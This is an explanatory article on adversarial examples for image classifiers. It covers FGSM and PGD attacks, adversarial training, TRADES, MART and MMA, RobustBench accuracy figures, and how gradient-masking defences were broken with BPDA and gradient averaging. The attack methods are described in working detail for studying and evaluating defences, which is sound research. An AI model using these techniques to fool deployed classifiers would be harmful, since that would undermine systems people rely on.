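# Adversarial training and curvature or linearity regularisers: accuracy under strong multi-step attacks

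## Evasion attacks, perturbation limits and robust accuracy

An evasion attack changes an input at test time so that a trained classifier gives the wrong answer. In image recognition, the change can be too slight for a person to see. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The modern study of the subject began with two papers from 2013. Battista Biggio and colleagues studied evasion at test time, and Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that state-of-the-art neural networks misclassify images barely different from ones they get right. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) put the literature at more than 3,000 papers and noted that it was often unclear which defences improved robustness and which only made it look higher under the usual attacks.

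Adversarial training fits the model to attacked inputs and is one of the few defences to have remained effective. A related family, the smoothness regularisers, adds a penalty where the loss is steep, curved or non-linear around a training input. Both depend on the shape of the loss near an input and on how well an attacker can search that neighbourhood.

### The loss as a function of the input

A classifier with K classes turns an input x into K numbers, the logits z(1) to z(K), and predicts the class with the largest one. The softmax function converts logits to probabilities:

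p(j) = exp(z(j)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))]

If y is the correct class, the cross-entropy loss is L(x, y) = −log p(y). For example, logits of 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%, so the loss is 0.17 if the first class is correct and 2.17 if the second is.

The loss does not always determine whether a prediction is correct. With ten classes, a cross-entropy loss below log 2 (0.69) guarantees a correct prediction and a loss above log 10 (2.30) guarantees a wrong one, but between those values the prediction can be right or wrong. An attack that maximises the loss is therefore optimising a proxy for misclassification.

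Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. The loss surface, in this setting, is the loss seen as a function of the input with the weights frozen. One forward and one backward pass through the network yield its gradient ∇L, an array the size of the image, with one number per colour value giving how fast the loss would rise if that value rose. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it out in terms of the logits:

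∇L = −(1 − p(y)) ∇z(y) + Σ p(j) ∇z(j), with the sum over the wrong classes j

Moving along this gradient lowers the correct logit and raises the wrong ones, with the most weight on the most probable wrong class. When p(y) is almost exactly 1, every term in the gradient shrinks towards zero. This is one cause of gradient masking, where adversarial examples still exist but an attack cannot find them by following gradients.

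Most of the experiments use small images. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each image has three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. CIFAR-100 has the same format but 100 classes, with only 500 training images each. The usual version of ImageNet contains larger photographs from 1,000 classes. At the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, each photograph has 150,528 numbers. Some early work used MNIST, which contains grey-scale handwritten digits.

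The typical network is a WideResNet. A residual network is a stack of blocks, each of which computes a correction and adds it to its input. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) gave the blocks more feature channels and used far fewer layers than the deepest networks of the time. WideResNet-28-10 has 28 convolutional layers, and its blocks are 10 times as wide as in the original design. It has 36.5 million parameters and, with ordinary training, misclassified 4.17% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Smaller experiments often use ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network of normal width.

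### What the attacker knows and may change

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker's goal here is to cause any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack aims at a particular one. The attacker has the full model, including its weights, and knows how the defence works. This assumption comes from cryptography, where designers expect an opponent to learn the algorithm. It is also safe, because a defence that survives an attacker with full knowledge also survives one with less, but the reverse does not hold.

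The attacker's capability is set by a limit on the perturbation δ, the difference between the attacked image and the original. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single colour value, and the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual ℓ∞ limit on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, which lets each of an image's 3,072 values change by up to eight of the 256 brightness levels. On ImageNet the usual limit is 4/255. The common ℓ2 limit on the CIFAR sets is 0.5, which makes the allowed region a ball instead of a cube. The two CIFAR limits are far from equivalent, since a perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit.

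Researchers choose ε so that the true label should stay the same everywhere inside the limit. If ε is too large, the task becomes impossible, because an attacker who can change every pixel value by 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used this argument in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) to refute an earlier defence paper's claim of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. The earlier paper had tested its defence only against a one-step attack.

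Real attackers have no reason to stay within an ℓ∞ limit. They can rotate an image or put a sticker on the object. Carlini and colleagues concede that the threat model is highly limited, but defend it on two grounds. They argue that it is precise enough for an experiment to refute a claim of robustness, and that a model that fails against tiny bounded perturbations will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker, although withstanding those perturbations does not guarantee robustness to realistic attacks.

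### One step on a linear model

The attacker tries to maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ within the limit. This is also the inner maximisation in adversarial training. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derives the exact solution for a linear model.

Take a two-class model whose score is w·x + b, with a positive score meaning the correct class. A perturbation changes the score by the sum of w(i)δ(i) over all inputs i. No single term can lower it by more than ε|w(i)|, and the attacker gets that much from every term at once by moving each input by ε against the sign of its weight. The largest possible shift is therefore ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 3,072 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, that is

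(8/255) × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96

If the score is a log-odds, a shift of this size lowers an image's score from 0.50 to −0.46 and the probability of the correct class from 62% to 39%, even though no input changes by more than 3% of its range.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If every weight has magnitude 0.01 and each input moves up or down by ε with equal probability, most of the contributions cancel and the typical shift is about 0.017, roughly 55 times smaller than the worst case. The gap widens with dimension because the worst-case shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the typical random shift grows only with its square root. With ImageNet's 150,528 inputs, the same average weight and half the ε, the worst-case shift would be about 24.

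Goodfellow and colleagues turned this calculation into an attack on any differentiable model, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

FGSM treats the loss as linear around x and moves in one step to the corner of the allowed cube where a linear loss would be highest. For a linear classifier, the gradient has the same signs everywhere, so this step reaches the maximum loss within the cube. On a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised the error to 99%.

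### Why several steps find more

FGSM also fools ordinary deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as evidence that such networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, but a step can raise the loss a good deal even if the loss is not linear along the way. Networks made of piecewise-linear units divide the input space into regions, and their logits are exactly linear inside each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found in its tests that images and their FGSM counterparts lay in different regions, and that there was significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

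A loss in one dimension is enough to show the damage that curvature can do. Let δ be the change to a single input, in units of ε, so that it may run from −1 to 1. Suppose there are two classes and that, to the right of the original input, the loss is

L(δ) = 0.55 + 0.8δ − δ²

The slope at δ = 0 is positive, so FGSM moves right by the full allowance, to δ = 1. An attack that takes steps of 0.2 and recomputes the slope after each one goes to 0.2 and then to 0.4, where it stops because the slope is zero.

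| Point | δ | Loss | Probability of correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0 | 0.55 | 58% |
| FGSM | 1 | 0.35 | 70% |
| One small step | 0.2 | 0.67 | 51% |
| Two small steps | 0.4 | 0.71 | 49% |

FGSM overshoots the loss peak and ends at a point where the model is more confident in the right answer than before. Two shorter steps in the same direction produce an error. A test with FGSM alone would therefore record the model as robust at this input.

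Projected gradient descent, or PGD, applies the same idea in all dimensions at once. (The name comes from minimisation; here the method descends on the negative of the loss.) Its update is

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ]

where α is the step size and Π the projection back into the allowed region. Under an ℓ∞ limit one run goes as follows.

1. Add to every colour value a random number between −ε and ε, so that the search begins somewhere inside the allowed cube and not at its centre.
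2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project. Any value that now lies more than ε from the original goes back to the nearest permitted value, and any value below 0 or above 1 goes back into the range of a valid image.
5. Repeat from the second step a fixed number of times. PGD-20 means 20 repetitions.
6. If the model still gives the right label, start again from a new random point. The attack succeeds on an image if any of these restarts does.

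Under an ℓ2 limit, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length α, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer.

The step size matters because an attack may not reach the edge of the region if its steps are too small, and bounces back and forth across a peak if they are too large. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against seven steps of 2 brightness levels each, with ε = 8 levels. Seven such steps cover 14 levels, which is enough to get from the centre of the cube to its edge (8 levels) but not from one side to the other (16 levels). Their hardest test used 20 steps of the same size. The basic iterative method, an older attack, is nearly the same but has no random start.

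Random restarts help an attack because the loss surface can have several peaks. Suppose a one-dimensional loss has a low peak on the right, where the predicted label doesn't change, and a higher peak on the left, beyond a valley at δ = −0.3. An attack that always starts from the original input will always climb the low peak. A start drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 falls to the left of the valley with probability 0.35, so the chance that ten independent starts all miss that side is about 1.3%.

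Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at points far apart from one another but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better maxima than PGD does, but allowed that isolated higher maxima might exist.

Their own accuracy figures fit the conjecture only roughly. Their MNIST network's accuracy was 93.2% under 40 steps from one start, 90.4% under 40 steps with 20 restarts, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a clearer case on CIFAR-10. Increasing the attack to 100 steps without restarts lowered accuracy from 57.4% to 57.2%, which looks like convergence, but 100 steps with 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%. That last figure comes from only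 1,000 test images and has a sampling error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the true drop could be a good deal smaller, though it is unlikely to be noise alone.

### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, in the strict sense, is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the limit. A zero perturbation is within the limit, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

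Computing exact robust accuracy under an ℓp limit is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues note, so researchers run an attack and count the images that are still classified correctly. Anyone can verify a successful attack by checking that the image is misclassified, but an attack can fail either because no adversarial example exists or because the search missed it. The count treats both cases as robust, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value for those test images, and a better attack can only lower it.

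Stronger attacks tighten the bound, so a robust accuracy means little unless the attack is named. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. With the same weights and ε, it scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Croce and Hein later measured 44.04% on the public version of the model with AutoAttack, their fixed set of four attacks, which is now the standard test.

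The RobustBench leaderboard, the most widely used benchmark of its kind according to *VanillaBench* (2026), lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest accuracy that any known attack has reached. The two figures are equal or close for most entries. MeanSparse, a 2024 model, has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 73.10% under an attack adapted to its extra component.

Certified methods prove a lower bound on robust accuracy, but for most networks it is far below the upper bound obtained from attacks. The two bounds nearly meet for one small network on the leaderboard, which has a certified robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

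The last entry in the same table is a WideResNet-28-10 trained without any defence. It classifies 94.78% of the clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 0.0% under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. Here the upper bound equals the true value, since accuracy cannot go below zero.

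## 2014 to 2020: adversarial training on one-step and multi-step attacks

Adversarial training began as a way to improve accuracy on ordinary images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that would make a network give an image x a chosen wrong label l. They minimised

c‖r‖ + L(x + r, l)

with a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS, and searched over the constant c for a value at which the network just switched to the wrong label. They then kept a pool of such examples, replaced part of it continually with new ones, and mixed it into the MNIST training set. A small network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%. The same network had an error of 1.6% with a penalty on large weights alone, and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. These are errors on clean digits. The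 gain also depended on perturbing the outputs of the hidden layers, since perturbing the input alone did not help.

L-BFGS needs many passes through the network for every image, which made large experiments impractical. FGSM needs one gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues could therefore attack each training image afresh at every update, using the current weights, and train on the average of two losses:

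½ L(x, y) + ½ L(x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)), y)

On MNIST with ε = 0.25, adversarial training cut a network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error on clean examples also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network reached 0.78%. In a control, training on random noise of the same size left error on FGSM examples at 86% to 90%, as one would expect if random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out. The adversarially trained network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still high, at 81.4%.

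### Linearity as the suspected cause

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as rare "pockets" in the input space that random sampling would almost never hit. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to excessive linearity instead, and *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linearity explanation as "currently generally accepted".

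Besides the success of FGSM, they found that adversarial examples filled long unbroken stretches along the FGSM direction, which suggests that the examples do not lie in scattered pockets. They also found that different models tended to make the same mistakes. When a deep network and a plain linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The rate was only 54.3% for the deep network and a radial basis function network, a strongly non-linear model whose units respond only near particular points.

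For a linear model, adversarial training has an exact form. With labels y = ±1 and a score w·x + b, the logistic loss under the worst perturbation is

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. This resembles an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights, except that the penalty sits inside the loss. Once the model classifies an image by a wide margin, the whole expression is close to zero and the penalty fades with it.

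*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found extra non-linearity along the FGSM direction, which is evidence against deep networks being linear within the perturbation limit. If they were linear there, FGSM would solve the inner maximisation exactly and one-step training would be enough. The first experiments on large images had already shown that one-step training was insufficient.

### One-step training on ImageNet and label leaking

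Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3, a large convolutional network, on 50 machines. They attacked half of the images in each batch of 32. They drew a new ε for every image, up to 16 brightness levels, because networks trained at a single ε became robust only at that ε. Their one-step attack resembled FGSM but moved the image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability.

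| Attack at ε = 8/255 | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 26.4% | 23.5% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 1.8% | 3.0% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy against the attack used in training by 47 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. An attack with ten steps of one brightness level each removed nearly all of the gain, and the defended network was slightly less accurate than the undefended one under the basic iterative method.

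A network trained on FGSM images classified 76.6% of clean images correctly but 88.7% of FGSM images at ε = 8/255, so the attack raised its accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, and a single step is so simple and predictable that a network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. They recommended attacks that do not use the true label, and the effect vanished with these in their experiments. It also vanished under iterative attacks, whose perturbations are more varied.

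Label leaking may not fully explain the effect, since *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) also reports it for attacks made without true labels. Its measurements suggested that, for small ε, a step along the gradient sign could lower the loss. In that case, training has changed the loss surface so that the gradient at the clean image misdirects the attack, which is called gradient masking.

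Kurakin and colleagues also trained on iterative attacks. This took a lot of computation, lowered clean accuracy and produced no robustness. They guessed that much larger models might be necessary. In their one-step experiments, robustness had kept improving as they widened the network, up to twice its normal width.

### Training on PGD

Mądry and colleagues got multi-step training to work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the following year. They started from an objective that has a long history in robust optimisation:

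min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the weights and E for the average over images and labels. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is training. The formula does not specify a particular attack. If the inner maximum for an image is below log 2, every perturbation within the limit leaves the prediction correct. FGSM training fits the same scheme, with a linear approximation in place of the true maximum.

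For CIFAR-10 the training loop runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of images and labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and attack each image with PGD-7 from a random start.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images with their original labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights. Treat the perturbations as constants.
4. Update the weights, discard the attacked images and take the next batch.

The batch contains no clean images, unlike in the earlier one-step work. One random start per image is enough, because the image gets a new start each time it is used in training. The seven attack steps add seven forward and backward passes to the usual one, so training takes about eight times as much computation. This was a serious obstacle on ImageNet. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), the first work to run PGD training at that scale, used 53 machines with one graphics card each.

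### Danskin's theorem and its gap

The third step of the loop looks like a shortcut. When the weights change, the worst perturbation changes too, and the gradient ignores this. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, gives conditions under which it is safe to do so. Write φ(θ) for the largest loss within the limit, and suppose that a single perturbation δ* attains it and that the loss is continuously differentiable in the weights. Then

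∇φ(θ) = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

A small change in the weights may shift δ* slightly, but δ* is already the attacker's best choice, so the shift doesn't change the loss to first order.

Mądry and colleagues also derived a corollary that, even if several perturbations tie for the maximum, stepping against the gradient at any one of them lowers φ. Latorre et al. showed that this is false by constructing a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. A model with two weights illustrates the problem. Suppose perturbations A and B give equal loss, with weight gradients (3, 1) and (−1, 1). PGD finds A, and training moves the weights by −0.1 × (3, 1) = (−0.3, −0.1). To first order, the loss at A falls by 1.0 but the loss at B rises by 0.2, so the maximum over the two goes up. A step of (0, −0.1) would have lowered both losses by 0.1, but A's gradient alone isn't enough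 to find it. The original proof showed that φ rises along the gradient and assumed that it falls in the opposite direction, which does not follow when there are ties.

Two more of the theorem's conditions fail in practice. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, are not differentiable everywhere. Mądry and colleagues reasonably dismissed this because training almost never reaches the exact points where the derivative is undefined. The more serious problem is that PGD finds local maxima, and none is guaranteed to be the global one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that a suboptimal perturbation can produce a useless update direction, and gives an example in which the gradient is zero and training stops. Mądry and colleagues had partly addressed this problem by noting that a local maximum is the global one if the attacker is restricted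 to a small region around it, so the update at least makes progress against the adversarial example that PGD found.

Whether PGD gets close enough to the true maximum therefore has to be tested by experiment. The 100,000 random restarts described earlier ended at very similar losses. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the cube, and their perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another. On a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. So there are many separate peaks of nearly the same height, and it matters little for training which one PGD reaches. The loss on attacked images also fell steadily during training, which would be unlikely if the update directions were often useless.

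Latorre et al. proposed a method that uses several perturbations to find a true descent direction. On CIFAR-10, it increased robustness faster early in training. But ordinary PGD training still did better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, which most networks in this field use, and Latorre et al. concede that current theory cannot explain why.

### Network size and the results by attack

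A simple boundary may separate a set of points without separating the cubes around them, so robust classification should need a more flexible model. Mądry and colleagues tested this by repeatedly doubling the size of a small MNIST network. The smallest versions could learn to classify clean digits, but under PGD training they predicted the same class for every image. Larger versions trained successfully, and the loss on attacked images kept falling as network size increased.

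On CIFAR-10, a residual network trained on PGD had an accuracy of 79.4% on clean images and 43.7% under PGD-20. A network with layers ten times as wide had 87.3% and 45.8%, so the extra width mostly improved clean accuracy. The choice of training attack affected PGD-20 accuracy far more than width did. The wide network scored 3.5% under PGD-20 after ordinary training and 0.0% after FGSM training. Label leaking occurred on this dataset too, as the FGSM-trained network classified 95.1% of FGSM images correctly but only 90.3% of clean ones.

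The accuracy of the two main PGD-trained networks depends on the attack. The perturbation limit is ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD as in training (40 steps on MNIST, 7 on CIFAR-10) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Hardest PGD test (100 steps with 20 restarts; 20 steps) | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD on the margin between logits (40 steps; 30 steps) | 94.0% | 46.8% |
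| PGD examples made on a second network trained the same way | 96.0% | 64.2% |
| PGD examples made on an undefended copy | not reported | 86.0% |

The last two rows are for an attacker who cannot see the model and has to transfer adversarial examples from another one. Examples from an undefended network barely reduced the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy, so a test with only those would have made it look almost perfectly robust.

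MNIST was a special case. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their robust network used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter simply applies a threshold to each pixel. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so a threshold between the two removes most perturbations. Natural colour images can't be protected this easily. Thresholding is also not enough by itself. When the researchers built the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

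The CIFAR-10 result has held up well. RobustBench lists 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than two points below the original 45.8%, while many other defences from that time later lost nearly all their robust accuracy under better attacks. RobustBench also lists a slightly different clean accuracy (87.14% rather than 87.3%), so the two results may not come from the same weights or preprocessing.

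### TRADES

PGD training has a single loss for two aims, to classify the image correctly and to keep the answer stable nearby. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated them. An image counts towards robust error if the model misclassifies it as it stands, or if the model classifies it correctly but a decision boundary lies within ε. These cases do not overlap, so

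robust error = natural error + boundary error

Based on RobustBench figures, Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network has a natural error of 12.9% and a boundary error of at least 43.1%. More than three-quarters of its errors under attack are therefore on images it classifies correctly when they are unperturbed.

Zhang and colleagues used a toy problem to show that natural error and robust error can conflict. Inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label alternates between intervals of length ε, which is also the perturbation limit. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every input is within ε of a boundary. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because no attack can change its answer. The example proves that a conflict is possible, but not that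 one must exist for real images, because researchers try to choose an ε too small to change the correct label of a real image.

Their method, TRADES, replaces the two error counts with quantities that gradient descent can handle:

L(x, y) + β · max over δ of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(j) log(p(j)/q(j)), measures how far the probabilities q differ from p. Zhang and colleagues wrote the weight as 1/λ, but β is now the usual symbol. For two classes, they proved that a loss of this form is an upper bound on robust error, and that no tighter bound holds for every distribution and classifier. All the image experiments use a heuristic extension to many classes.

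The first term pulls the outputs towards the labels and is the only one that contains the true label y. The KL term compares the network's output on the attacked image with its output on the clean one. It is zero when the output is constant throughout the allowed region, whether or not the prediction is correct, so minimising it pushes decision boundaries away from the training images. It can also be computed on unlabelled images.

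A two-class example shows what β does. Suppose three networks assign the following probabilities to the correct class of one image.

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| Attacked image | 40% | 70% | 50% |
| Cross-entropy on the clean image | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| KL divergence | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Total loss, β = 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
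| Total loss, β = 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Total loss, β = 6 | 4.24 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Total loss, β = 20 | 14.00 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

At β = 0.1, network A has the lowest loss, although it is right only on the clean image, where it is the most accurate of the three, and wrong on the attacked one. From about β = 0.26, the loss is lowest for B, which is less confident than A but right on both images. Above about β = 18, it is lowest for C, which gives the same answer for every input.

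TRADES makes one change to ordinary PGD for its inner search, adding a tiny amount of random noise to the clean image before taking ten steps. The KL term is at its minimum of zero at the clean image, so its gradient there is also zero, and without the noise the attack would never move.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of β on a ResNet-18 under PGD-20. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0% and raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7%, a gain of about four points for every point lost. From 1 to 5 the exchange was nearly even, with clean accuracy falling to 81.7% and robust accuracy rising to 50.6%. For their main model, a WideResNet-34-10, they chose β = 6 and reported 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% under PGD-20. The same attack left the network of Mądry and colleagues at 47.04%. (That is higher than the 45.8% in the original paper because Zhang and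 colleagues used smaller steps and a very slightly smaller ε, 0.031. Even "PGD-20" is not one fixed test.)

Increasing the attack on TRADES from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered its accuracy by only 0.18 points, to 56.43%. AutoAttack later lowered it to 53.08%, so even the 1,000-step PGD attack had overestimated accuracy by more than three points. TRADES kept most of its lead over the other method, which was 9.6 points under Zhang and colleagues' PGD-20 and 9.0 under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues split robust error into natural error and boundary error. By the AutoAttack figures, TRADES had 2.2 points more natural error than the other method and 11.3 points less boundary error.

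### MART and MMA

For an image that the network already gets wrong, the KL term in TRADES favours keeping the wrong answer stable. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) studied how such images affect robustness. They took the 13% of CIFAR-10 training images that an adversarially trained network misclassified, along with an equal number that it classified correctly, and retrained the network several times with one group or the other treated differently. Leaving the misclassified images unattacked during training sharply reduced robustness on the test set, while leaving the correctly classified group unattacked made little difference. Using FGSM rather than PGD to attack the misclassified images hardly changed robustness, but adding a KL term for them improved it considerably.

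Their method, MART, changes the loss in two ways. It trains on the attacked image with the true label, as PGD training does, and adds a term that penalises the most probable wrong class:

−log p(y) − log(1 − largest wrong probability), both on the attacked image

It then adds the KL term of TRADES, multiplied by 1 − p(y), where p(y) is the probability the network gives the correct class on the clean image. The weight is 0.1 when this probability is 90% and 0.8 when it is 20%, so most of the smoothing applies to images that the network classifies poorly.

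Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, replaced the fixed perturbation limit ε with one set for each image. A fixed ε can be too large for an image near another class and too small for one far from any other class. For each correctly classified image, max-margin adversarial training estimates the margin, which is the distance to the nearest decision boundary. It runs PGD at an initial perturbation size, then scales the perturbation until it just reaches the boundary. Training lowers the loss at that point. Ding and colleagues proved that this moves the boundary away from the image if the point is the nearest one on the boundary and the training step is small enough. The method stops increasing the margin once it exceeds a set maximum. It trains on misclassified images unperturbed, which was the change that reduced robustness most in the experiments of Wang and colleagues.

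RobustBench lists AutoAttack results for all of these methods on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 (0.031 for TRADES). The early-stopped entry is ordinary PGD training that was stopped before robust accuracy on unseen images began to decline.

| Method | Network | Extra images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (2017) | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| MMA | WideResNet-28-4 | none | 84.36% | 41.44% |
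| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| PGD training, stopped early (2020) | WideResNet-34-20 | none | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| MART | WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 unlabelled | 87.50% | 56.29% |

MART's lead over TRADES is weak evidence that its loss function is better, because its WideResNet-28-10 was trained with 500,000 unlabelled images, according to the code page of Wang and colleagues. The page lists a separate WideResNet-34-10 trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Another model with the same architecture and extra data as MART's WideResNet-28-10, from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), has 59.53% on the leaderboard, three points more than MART. MMA is at a disadvantage because its network is less than half as wide as the others. Ding and colleagues were also aiming for good average accuracy over a range of perturbation sizes, which a test at a single ε does not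 measure.

TRADES and the 2017 model are the closest match, with the same type of network and no extra images, but even their nine-point gap is not all due to the loss. PGD training with early stopping does as well as TRADES, though on a network twice as wide. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2021) compared the code behind the two results and found different settings for weight decay, the random start of the attack and batch normalisation during the attack, any of which could shift robust accuracy. Progress has been slow since then when the network and data are held fixed. The highest RobustBench entry for a WideResNet-34-10 without added images is 58.04%, from *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), five points above TRADES.

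## 2018 to 2020: defences that failed under stronger attacks, and the tests that exposed them

Unlike PGD training and TRADES, many defences from the same years lost most or all of their robust accuracy when they were tested with better attacks. The original tests had often missed adversarial examples because of gradient masking, which can be accidental or deliberate.

### Flat and jagged losses

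Two one-dimensional losses show how masking makes an attack fail. As before, δ is the change to a single input in units of ε, and it runs from −1 to 1. With two classes, the model is wrong wherever the loss is above 0.69.

In the first case, the loss is 0.2 everywhere between δ = −0.6 and δ = 0.6 and 1.5 beyond, so the model gives the correct class a probability of 82% inside that range and 22% outside it. The slope at the original input is zero, so FGSM doesn't move, and neither does PGD if it starts there. Random starts solve the problem in one dimension, because 40% of them land where the loss is high. With 3,072 inputs, the high-loss region can be so small a part of the cube that no random start lands in it.

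In the second case, the loss is jagged. It falls with a slope of −1 along stretches 0.1 wide and jumps up by 0.14 at the end of each one, so overall it rises to the right. The original input is in the middle of a stretch, with a loss of 0.55. PGD computes the gradient there exactly, but that slope holds for only 0.05 in either direction. Because the slope is negative, PGD moves left. With steps of 0.2, it reaches δ = −1, where the loss is 0.15 and the model gives the right answer a probability of 86%. A cruder attack ignores the gradient and compares the loss at δ = 0.3 (0.67) with the loss at δ = −0.3 (0.43), so it moves right. After two steps of 0.2, the loss is 0.71 and the prediction is wrong.

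### Nine defences from one conference

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. All nine were presented as robust against an attacker with full knowledge, but none had a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these seven completely and the other partially.

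Some of the seven contained a step with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the colour usually leaves the row unchanged, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues got round this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real network forwards, but replaces the encoding with a smooth ramp when it computes the gradient. Each gradient is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 fell from 50% to 0%.

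The designers had also combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. BPDA lowered that to 30%, below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues list for PGD training without the encoding. The attack used in training had been too weak, so the network had not learned to resist a strong one.

Randomness was another cause. Stochastic activation pruning switches off units at random when the network classifies an image, which makes any single gradient unreliable. Its designers had tested it only with an attack that takes one gradient step. Averaging the gradient over ten random draws at every step brought accuracy down to 0%. (The general method is expectation over transformation.)

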